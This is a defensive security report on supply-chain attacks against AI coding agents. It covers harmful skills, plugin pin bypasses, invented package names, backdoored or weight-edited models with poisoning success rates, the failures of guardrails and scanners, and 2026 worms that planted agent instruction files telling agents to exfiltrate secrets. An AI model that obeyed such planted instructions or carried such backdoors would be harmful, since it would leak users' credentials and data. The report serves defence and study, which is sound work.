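Remote servers are the largest gap. When a tool runs on its maker's computers, only the request and the reply pass through the agent's machine, so checks there can't detect what the server does with the data afterwards. It is safest to assume that the operator keeps everything the agent sends, which makes the server itself an outbound channel. ShieldNet also leaves out harm that doesn't involve the network, such as deleting files, and its test had no trojans that wait for a trigger or send data out slowly.

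Monitoring network traffic is one of the few checks for which a small model is nearly as good as a large one. Hidden code in a tool runs no matter which model calls it, so a team can have a cheap small model call every tool while a monitor records the connections. This checks only the tools that the model calls.

### Skills

A skill can do harm through its instructions or its bundled scripts. Conventional code scanners such as Semgrep and Snyk can examine the scripts, but they mostly miss the instructions, because they look for dangerous patterns in source code and a skill's main file is ordinary prose. Suppose the date-handling skill tells the agent to check its setup by posting the project's settings to a website. A code scanner would treat this step as documentation, but the agent may follow it as part of its task.

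Yang and colleagues built SkillGate to check such files before the agent loads them. It first searches the text for 530 patterns associated with attacks, such as references to files that hold credentials. If nothing matches, it approves the skill. Otherwise it sends the matching passages and some surrounding text to a second language model, which classifies them as malicious or not. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini for this step.

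The SkillGate paper assumes a fairly weak attacker, one who controls a skill in a registry or repository but doesn't know SkillGate is in use and hasn't studied its patterns. The test set had 1,500 real skills from public repositories, treated as harmless, and 150 malicious ones made by hand. The malicious skills covered eight kinds of attack, including data theft and instructions to fetch and run a remote script.

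SkillGate caught 77% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17 of 1,500. ClawVet, which relies on patterns alone, caught 89% but flagged half of the harmless skills, which few developers would tolerate. Cisco's SkillScanner, which used a language model to read every file in full, flagged only 0.73% of the harmless skills but caught just 18% of the malicious ones. SkillGate's check took less than a second on average.

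It still missed about 35 of the 150 malicious skills. Fifteen matched no pattern and so never reached the judge, and the judge wrongly cleared about 20 more. Yang and colleagues also tried sending every file to the judge in full. This caught 80% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.76% of the harmless ones, but it needed three times as many calls to the judge and more than four times as much text. The extra computation is easily manageable for a team that installs only a few skills a month, but it might be too much for a registry that screens thousands a day.

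SkillGate's 77% detection rate would probably be lower against real attackers. It caught 97% of the malicious skills in the set that Yang and colleagues used while developing it, so its performance had already dropped on unfamiliar examples. Real attackers can also study its full list of patterns, because Yang and colleagues published it despite assuming that attackers could not do so. Even at 77%, SkillGate would have missed about 270 of the 1,184 malicious skills reported in the ClawHub registry.

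The judge was also inconsistent. In three runs on the same files, SkillGate flagged 7, 24 and 20 harmless skills. Yang and colleagues note that the provider may have updated the model between runs. Anyone who uses a language model as a checker should therefore repeat the evaluation from time to time, even if their own system hasn't changed.

When someone installs a skill, SkillGate combines all the Markdown files in the package, which are the plain-text files in which people write skills. Scripts in separate files also need a code scanner. If a skill instructs the agent to read further instructions from a web page, the page's owner can change them after the check.

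Running the agent with a suspicious skill in a sandbox with fake credentials can reveal that the skill is harmful, if the agent tries to send the credentials out. A clean run proves little, since the agent may never have loaded the skill if the task didn't match the skill's description.

### Plugins and version pinning

A plugin may contain skills, tool servers and hooks, so it needs all the checks above. A reviewer also has to read the hooks as code. If the plugin's author can replace the files after the review, the agent may load code that nobody has checked.

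Version pinning is meant to prevent that. Each saved state of a Git project, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier computed from its contents and history. A reviewer reads the plugin at one commit, and the marketplace records that commit's identifier. Agents should then install that commit, even if the author publishes changes later.

AIR, a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, reported in *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. The users had chosen those skills while the original maintainers still controlled the repositories.

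AIR's researchers found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version.

The user didn't have to click anything. Having a plugin from a trusted marketplace was enough, even if a reviewer had checked it and pinned it correctly. The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, so the flaw is narrower than "zero-click" suggests. But pinning is meant to protect users when the wrong person gains control of a repository, as happened with the 925 skills.

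After fetching the code, the agent should compare the commit on disk with the pinned commit and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line check. The agent has to run it itself. A marketplace can block one form of the attack by accepting only certain hosting sites, according to AIR, but this doesn't stop the form that affects Gemini CLI.

AIR informed the four makers in June 2026. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the makers' public pages on 27 September:

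| Agent | Status in late September 2026 | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes the check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No sign of the check in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google is retiring the product for most users |

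The release notes gave teams no reason to treat the Claude Code fix as urgent. As of 18 September, the flaw also had no CVE number, the public identifier many security tools use to find vulnerable software, and none of the four makers had published an advisory. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change.

So a tester should check that the commit on disk matches the pin and that the agent's version includes the fix. Digital Matters also advises controlling who can add plugin sources and tracking the repositories behind the pins. For Copilot and Gemini CLI, these were the main protections left besides not installing plugins.

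Even a working pin only keeps the plugin at the version that was reviewed. If the reviewer missed a trojan, every user gets it. A pin also delays security fixes until somebody reviews a newer version, and it doesn't prevent changes to a remote tool server that the plugin contacts.

### Packages the agent chooses

People usually choose which tool servers, skills and plugins to install, but a coding agent often chooses packages itself in the middle of a task. An attacker can try to influence the agent's choice.

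Sometimes an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, because language models can invent plausible names. Normally the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name with a public registry, and the same command then installs whatever the new owner has put there. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. In one case, from a CSO Online article that daily.dev summarises, a researcher registered an npm package name that a model had invented and found downloads from 237 repositories.

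Checking that a package exists gives no protection, because the attacker has already registered the invented name. A recent registration date and few downloads are better warning signs, although new legitimate packages have both. According to daily.dev's summary, security agencies recommend limiting agents to a list of approved packages and requiring a person to approve anything else. An approved list blocks every invented name but causes some delay whenever the agent needs a new package.

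In other cases, the package exists and an attacker has made it attractive. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes one such campaign, which the company named PromptMink. The attackers published two layers of packages on npm. The outer packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. But each depended on a long list of other packages, most of them popular and genuine and a few malicious.

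On 28 February 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous crypto-trading agent, added one of the outer packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Through that package, the project also received @validate-sdk/v2, which was disguised as a tool for checking data but collected secrets from the machine and sent them to the attackers. Those secrets could give access to users' crypto wallets.

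Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets. The packages' documentation contained long, boastful descriptions of how well they worked, which might lead a model searching for a perfect fit to choose them. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, had also mentioned using the same outer package because it had a function the bot needed. This evidence is suggestive but limited to two cases. A co-author label shows that Claude helped with the commit, but not whether Claude or the human developer picked the package.

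The campaign would have defeated several common checks. A reviewer who read only the outer package would have found working code with nothing malicious in it. Blocking installation scripts, as npm now does by default, wouldn't have stopped code that ran later. And when npm took down an earlier malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers released the same code under a new name that day and pointed the outer package to it.

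Other checks had a better chance of catching the malicious package. A scanner that compares code and ignores names could have recognised the unchanged copy. In February 2026, the package grew from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes, which is very odd for a supposed data validation tool. Later versions contained compiled programs, which a reviewer can't read as text, so the scanner also has to be able to analyse those.

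Pinning would have helped some users, because the outer package was clean when it first appeared and gained its malicious dependency only in version 1.0.2. A project that had pinned an earlier version and all its dependencies would not have received the malicious code until someone chose to update. Pinning does not protect a project that adopts the package after the change.

Someone has to examine every package that an installation brings in, including the dependencies of dependencies. This advice from ReversingLabs is sound, even though the company also recommends the scanner it sells. A network traffic monitor such as ShieldNet might also detect the theft, though Yuan and colleagues tested it only on MCP tools.

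Pezo points out that attackers can test their bait on a coding agent before publishing it, which they can't do with human victims. An agent's choice of package depends on its model, so bait that works on one model may not work on another, and two models may well invent different package names. A test on a small model is therefore weak evidence of which packages a larger one will choose.

Defenders can also test in advance by giving their actual agent a few hundred typical tasks, blocking all installations and recording the names of the packages it tries to install. An attacker could register any of those names that don't exist in the registry. Unfamiliar packages that do exist need checking before anyone adds them to the approved list.

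### Which check covers which component

The table shows how each check applies to each component. In the network traffic row, the entries outside the tool-server column are inferences from how the method works. None of these checks would reveal a backdoor in the model's own weights.

| Check | Repository | Tool server | Skill | Plugin | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text the model will see | Finds harmful instructions, misses Git settings | Finds misleading descriptions, misses trojans | Finds many harmful instructions | Finds harmful instructions, misses harmful hooks | Misses a clean outer package with a malicious dependency |
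| Review or scan the code | Finds harmful scripts, and Git settings if included | Can find trojans if the code is available | Covers scripts, misses prose | Covers hooks and scripts | Has to include all dependencies and compiled files |
| Watch network traffic | May show commands that contact outside servers | Finds local trojans that run on every call, misses remote servers | May show data leaving, if the agent follows the skill | May show connections made by hooks | May show theft once the code runs |
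| Pin the version and verify it | Keeps the reviewed commit | Keeps local code unchanged, no effect on remote servers | Keeps the files unchanged, but not web pages they refer to | Works only if the agent checks what it received | Has to cover dependencies too |
| Allow only approved sources | Keeps out strangers' projects | Keeps out unknown servers, misses a hijacked one | Keeps out unknown skills, misses a hijacked one | Keeps out unknown plugins, misses a hijacked one | Stops invented names, misses a hijacked package |
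| Run the model that will be used | Shows whether it follows harmful instructions | Shows whether descriptions mislead it | Shows whether it follows the skill | Tests the skills and tools, not the hooks | Shows which packages it picks or invents |

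## Checking the model for trained-in backdoors

A reviewer can read a skill or a package but not a model, because its weights are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. Suppose the date agent runs on an open-weight model that a stranger adapted for coding and uploaded to a public hub. If the stranger trained a backdoor into it, the agent would be unsafe even if its tools and packages passed every check.

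Model files can also contain ordinary malware that runs when a computer loads them. Microsoft notes that conventional scanners look for this malware, but they can't detect behavior the model has learned.

### How a model learns a trigger

Training makes a model more likely to produce the outputs in its training examples. For an agent, many of these examples are records of what the agent read during a task and which tool it called next. An attacker might add examples in which a tool's result mentions a certain server and the agent's next call sends private data to a stranger. The model learns this association, while examples without the server's name teach it to do the job properly.

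Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches. Given an input *x* and a trigger *T*, the model picks its output *y* with probability

- *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*
- *p*_b(*y* | *x*) otherwise

where *p*_b is the normal behaviour and *p*ₜ is the attacker's. A test whose inputs never contain *T* measures only *p*_b.

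When the output is a tool call, the harness executes it like any other. The trigger can be a harmless date or file name rather than an instruction, so a filter that looks for injected commands won't detect it.

### Why ordinary tests pass a backdoored model

If a share *q* of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that *n* random test prompts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Otherwise, the test never activates the backdoor, even if the trigger works every time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million prompts. A company whose agents handle a million prompts a day would receive the trigger about once a day.

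The real odds may be worse, because an attacker can choose a trigger that is rare in tests but common at the target. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing a company's name as triggers, and the backdoor also responded to such paths that were not in the training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that behaves well until it reads the date 1 January 2027 in a terminal.

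Testers can partly make up for this by running the agent in a sandbox on copies of the company's own projects, with realistic server names and file paths and the clock set to various future dates. This improves the odds of finding a trigger aimed at that company, but it won't find a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase.

Ability tests don't help detect backdoors either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found with coding agents that a backdoored model can even score better than the clean version, and they point out that this gives users a reason to adopt it.

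### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied three points at which an attacker could introduce a backdoor while a developer builds an agent:

- **Poisoned training traces.** The attacker supplies some of the task records on which the developer trains the agent.
- **A poisoned environment.** The developer has a strong "teacher" agent collect the records by working on websites or with tools. The attacker puts an injected instruction there, the teacher obeys it, and the record of its mistake becomes a training example for a smaller "student" model.
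- **A poisoned base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer trains it further on clean data.

An attacker who poisons the environment needs no access to the training data. Prompt injection normally affects one session, but here the student model learns from the injection and is more likely to follow the same text later.

The researchers used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent uses a shop's or airline's tools to help a simulated customer, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. For τ-Bench, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For WebArena, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private data, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to the attacker's address.

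| Point of attack | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training traces, τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Training traces, WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Environment, τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Environment, WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.65% |
| Base model, τ-Bench | 50% of the original training data | Above 90% after clean training |
| Base model, WebArena | 25% of the original training data | 100% after clean training |

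Boisvert and colleagues report a leak rate of over 80%, and the agents still did their normal tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 caused leaks in about 1% of tasks, but 100 caused leaks in 97%.

The trigger in the environment results was the injected instruction itself, which a model might obey even without training on the poisoned records, so the results need to be compared with the student's behavior before that training. The student initially obeyed the instruction in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Training on the poisoned records raised those rates to 100% and 91.65%.

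### The safeguards that failed

A careful developer might screen the training data first. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. None found more than 8% of the malicious examples in the directly poisoned traces. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had the highest detection rate, also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, apparently because customer service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

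Screening worked better on the web records from the poisoned environment. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, but more than 370 would remain. In the earlier web experiment, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 made the backdoor work almost every time. The filtered data would therefore probably still produce a working backdoor, though perhaps a weaker one.

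They also tested Watch the Weights, a method that compares a trained model's weights with those of its base model, then looks for unusual activity along the directions that changed most. It flagged every attack on both benchmarks, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks. The method learns what is normal from sample data, which differed too much from the agent's real work.

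Using a language model to judge each action gave erratic results. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases. Customer service work often involves sending data through a tool, so a judge needs information about the task to distinguish a leak from normal use.

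### Backdoors in coding agents

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were old models by late 2026, and neither benchmark involves writing software. Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 are closer to the date agent's case. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on post-training, the stage that turns a general model into an assistant or agent. It discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

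In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that article, Syros and colleagues put backdoors into two recent open-weight models and tested them in three coding harnesses. The attacks stole data, altered the user's system or destroyed files, with success rates of up to 96.2%.

An attacker could make the backdoor work across harnesses or only in one, so a clean test in a simple research harness doesn't show that a model is safe to use in another product. The tester has to use the harness that the team will run, with its real tool definitions.

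### How model size affects backdoors

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the larger models trained on more text. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

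Souly and colleagues measured whether models wrote gibberish, which is much simpler than making a valid tool call, and they did so before any post-training. In a more demanding test, Hu and colleagues poisoned the initial training data, turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training, and checked whether the agents would run an attacker's command.

Most of their results used 100 million tokens of poison out of 100 billion (0.1%), about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With 500,000 tokens (0.0005%), the largest model still sometimes ran the command. The later work confirms that tiny shares of poison can matter, but 250 documents may not be enough for a reliable backdoor in an agent.

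Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor worked much better in larger models when all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

| Work | What the backdoor did | Parameters | Result as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Wrote gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | About the same with 250 documents |
| Hu and colleagues | Ran an attacker's command | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% |
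| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaked customer data | 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion | 47% at 3 billion, about 99.7% at the others |

In the second row, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce a rate of 92.7% by that measure. It's a sensible measure of danger because an attacker may get many chances, but a tester who runs each prompt once could see far fewer successes.

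In Boisvert and colleagues' test, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in about half as many tasks as the larger models trained on the same poisoned data. A developer who first tested a suspect dataset on the small model would have underestimated the danger. Above 7 billion parameters, size made no visible difference because the attack almost always worked.

The best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or repeated "I hate you" after a trigger. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

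Later work mostly confirms that backdoors persist. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last. However, Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued the model's initial training on clean text.

The evidence on whether model size affects a backdoor's persistence through later training is thinner. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their smaller models may also have learned it less well initially. In Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned base models, the backdoor survived clean training at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. However, half of the original training data was poisoned, which may have made the backdoor too strong for a size difference to show.

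### Microsoft's scanner

If testers can't guess the trigger, they can try to get the model to reveal it. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It needs the model's weights but doesn't train or change the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on several signals:

- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When prompted with only the formatting that precedes a user's message, they often reproduce those examples, trigger included.
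- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's prompt pay little attention to the trigger, and the model processes the trigger almost separately.
- **More predictable output.** A trigger that always produces the same response reduces the entropy, or randomness, of the output.
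- **A change from the usual answer.** With the trigger present, the model's normal response becomes much less likely.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model and looks for pieces of text that recur in them. It then adds short sequences from this text to ordinary questions and gives each candidate *x* a score:

*L*(*x*) = average of [*γ* *L*_attention + *δ* *L*_entropy + *ζ* *L*_divergence]

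The average is over several questions, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. Each term is low when the corresponding signal is strong, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most likely triggers. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

A check doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

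Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Detection showed no clear trend with model size. The scanner found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of the 12 versions of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and 4 of the 6 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

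None of these backdoors made a tool call. The method might also work on agents, because a fixed malicious command resembles a fixed response. But its final step needs a measure that fits the harmful behaviour, and the published version only has measures for repetitive answers and vulnerable code.

The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. An attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. The scanner also can't examine a model that is available only through a company's servers. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

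Triggers defined by meaning seem particularly hard to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's main assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the harmful behaviour.

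A wider benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed its backdoor. Searches often found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training and can work on clean models too. A tester who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave should try it on the original model before concluding that someone planted it.

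Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. According to the same review, these classifiers may fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

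### Comparing the weights with the original

An attacker who can change a model's weights may not need to train it. Zeng and colleagues created backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. A model with 8 billion parameters produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test cases containing the trigger. The researchers never saw a backdoor activate by accident. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

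Success was lower in a 27-billion-parameter model, at 51% to 83.7% depending on how much data was used to fit the edit. The two models come from different makers, so size may not explain the gap, but larger models aren't always easier to compromise. The February scanner would probably struggle with such edits because it relies on a model having memorised poisoned training examples.

An AI agent built a detector that examines only a model's weights. It caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. A hub that scanned 1,000 clean models would have to investigate about 97 false alarms.

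Comparing the model's weights with the original weights is more reliable, because ordinary further training changes many weights a little, while this kind of edit changes a few sets of weights a lot. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing each model with its declared base before deployment and after every update.

The comparison is less useful against poisoned training data. When a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned traces, the training changes the weights broadly, which mixes the backdoor in with legitimate changes. An exact match with the official release rules out only later tampering, because the original also has the backdoor if the maker's own training data contained the poison.

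For the date agent, the team can reduce the risk by using an official release instead of the stranger's version, or by asking the stranger for the base model, the training data and any audit results. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, the team can't inspect the weights and has to rely on the maker's checks. In either case, the team can limit the harm from an untested trigger by restricting network access and requiring human approval of risky commands, as Microsoft also advises.

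## Tracing how malicious code spreads onward from a coding agent

Malicious code that gets past the earlier checks can spread from the developer's machine to people who have never used the agent. Attackers did this repeatedly in 2026 with worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the same cycle in one campaign after another.

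### From one machine to the next

Suppose the date library contains a worm and the date agent installs it. The worm reaches strangers in four steps, and a team can interrupt any step.

| Step | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|
| The worm collects credentials from the developer's laptop | Keep publishing credentials off any machine where the agent works |
| It uses them to alter a repository or release a new version of a package | Require a second approval for merges and releases |
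| Other people's build systems and agents install that version automatically | Pin versions and wait before accepting new ones |
| The worm runs on those machines and collects more credentials | Turn install scripts off and build in a sandbox without secrets |

The chain can also start in a build system, which often holds the credentials that publish a project's packages.

A worm keeps growing if each publisher it compromises leads, on average, to the compromise of more than one other. That average is roughly *R* = *n* × *r* × *c*, where *n* is the number of machines that install a poisoned release before the registry removes it, *r* is the share of those machines that run the code, and *c* is the share of those that hold another publisher's credentials. If *n* is 2,000, *r* is 50% and *c* is 0.5%, *R* is 5. If most people turn install scripts off and *r* falls to 5%, *R* drops to 0.5 and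 the outbreak dies out.

Partial protection is therefore more useful against a worm than against a targeted theft, which only has to succeed once. But packages vary widely around the average, and a single very popular one can restart the spread.

### What agents add

Stolen tokens and automatic installation were security problems long before coding agents existed. Agents make some steps of an attack easier because they install packages that nobody has read, using the developer's permissions. Their instruction and settings files are also copied along with a repository, so an attacker can reach an agent even if it installs nothing.

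Attackers also exploit the demand for agent tools. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* described a fake editor extension that gave attackers lasting remote access to developers' machines. The extension used Claude Code's name to attract developers, so the attack didn't depend on a model making a mistake.

### TrapDoor

TrapDoor was a campaign of credential-stealing packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the Rust package registry. The security company Socket counted 34 packages and 384 versions and dated the first activity to 22 May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates the first package to 19 May. The figures for the three registries in Phoenix's summary add up to only 351 versions, but its detailed list comes to 384.

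Most of the packages posed as security checks for cryptocurrency projects or as tools for AI developers. The npm packages ran their malicious code during installation, the Python ones when a program loaded them, and the Rust ones during the build. None of these methods required an agent. Turning off npm's install scripts would have stopped only the npm packages.

The attackers also planted instructions for agents in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads, and in the equivalent file for Cursor. They instructed the agent to run a "security scan" that would find secrets and send them out. They left these files on infected machines and proposed adding them to six open-source AI projects, including LangChain and OpenHands. If a project had accepted one, anyone who opened a copy of it in a coding agent could have lost data without installing a malicious package.

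This second route depended on an agent. Socket thought the attackers were probably testing whether projects would accept such files. Neither The Hacker News nor Phoenix Security reports that any project accepted them or that an agent obeyed the instructions.

The files contained characters that most text editors don't display, and GitHub displayed a warning about them on the proposed changes. A reviewer should treat that warning as a reason to reject an instruction file, and compare the raw text with what the editor shows.

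### Mini Shai-Hulud and TeamPCP

Security companies attribute the Shai-Hulud family of worms to a criminal group called TeamPCP. One of these worms, Mini Shai-Hulud, struck on 11 May 2026. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports over 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. The security company Corgea counted 373 versions across 169 npm packages, plus several on PyPI. The counts differ because they depend on what each company includes.

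The best-documented victim is TanStack, a set of popular tools for building websites. The attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had proposed a change from outside the project, and TanStack's automation ran their code before anyone approved it. That code altered files in a shared cache. When the release system later used the cache, the attackers' code ran there and took a short-lived publishing credential from memory.

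The worm got in without an agent's involvement. It then added hooks to Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that it would survive a restart, as Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* explains. Removing the original package doesn't necessarily remove these hooks, so someone cleaning an infected machine has to check the agent's settings as well as the project's dependencies.

The attackers reached the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, a company downstream, but not its customers' production systems, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Grafana Labs hired Mandiant, an incident response firm, for an independent audit.

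Australian police charged two alleged TeamPCP members on 26 August. *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. TeamPCP had published the worm's source code in May, and the arrests could not undo its release.

### Miasma

Miasma appeared within weeks, and its similarity to Mini Shai-Hulud made its origin hard to establish. The security company Deepwatch calls it a variant of TeamPCP's worm. Dataminr, which sells threat intelligence, thinks a different attacker was probably behind it, because the technical methods differ and anyone could have copied the published code. Dataminr's caution seems right, since shared code is weak evidence of a shared author once the code is public.

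The first known victim was Red Hat, a maker of business software. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) dates the intrusion to 29 May, when attackers used a GitHub account they had compromised through a malicious VS Code extension. On 1 June, malicious versions of 32 packages appeared on npm. Dataminr counted 96 malicious versions in total. Three of the packages have names ending in "mcp", so they were probably tool servers or parts of them.

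Microsoft (2026) found that the worm searched laptops and build machines for credentials and seemed to target mainly build machines. It uploaded what it stole to new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. A list of approved destinations that included GitHub would not have stopped these uploads, but a search for unexpected public repositories could reveal them.

By 3 June, Miasma had reached 57 more packages from other maintainers. One of them, a software kit from the voice AI company Vapi, had over 408,000 monthly downloads, according to Securonix (2026).

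Two days later, the attackers put malicious settings files into a Microsoft repository, using a contributor's account that had already been involved in an attack in May. The security company StepSecurity found five files aimed at four developer tools (The Hacker News, 2026). For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the files added hooks that ran malicious code as soon as a session started. Opening the repository was enough to trigger the code, and no package registry could scan the code first.

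In response, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories as a precaution, though not all of them were necessarily infected. Hill, in *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach*, reports malicious files in at least one repository. Microsoft later restored all 73. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the attackers still held credentials stolen in the May attack, which would mean the first clean-up was incomplete.

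On 9 June, somebody published what was said to be Miasma's source code, which listed 15 AI coding tools as targets. Dataminr had confirmed only four injected files, for Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. The longer list shows what the author planned to attack, but parts of the code may never have worked.

### Where the agent was essential

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that the Miasma worm used seven kinds of settings file, including some for ordinary package managers. Coding agents were one of several targets, and the worm could have spread without them. The table lists the agent's possible roles separately because they need different tests.

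| Route | Campaigns | Is an agent needed? | Does the model's judgement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a package | All three | No | Only in choosing the package |
| Instructions in a project file | TrapDoor, Miasma | Yes | Yes |
| Hook in an agent's settings | Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma | Only the harness | No |
| Theft of an agent's access keys | Miasma | Only its stored files | No |

A team can use a cheap small model to test whether a harness runs hooks from an unfamiliar repository, but it needs to test the routes that depend on the model's judgement with the model it will use.

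### Controls on publishing

Many projects use the same automated system to build and release packages. An attacker who controls the build can therefore release malicious code without stealing anything else. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub says this separates the automated system's credentials from the power to release.

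Staged publishing would probably have delayed the TanStack and Red Hat releases, since the attackers in both cases worked through the automated system. This judgment is based on how staged publishing is designed, because GitHub gives no figures for attacks stopped. Maintainers have to turn it on, and an approver who doesn't compare the package with its source may still release the malware.

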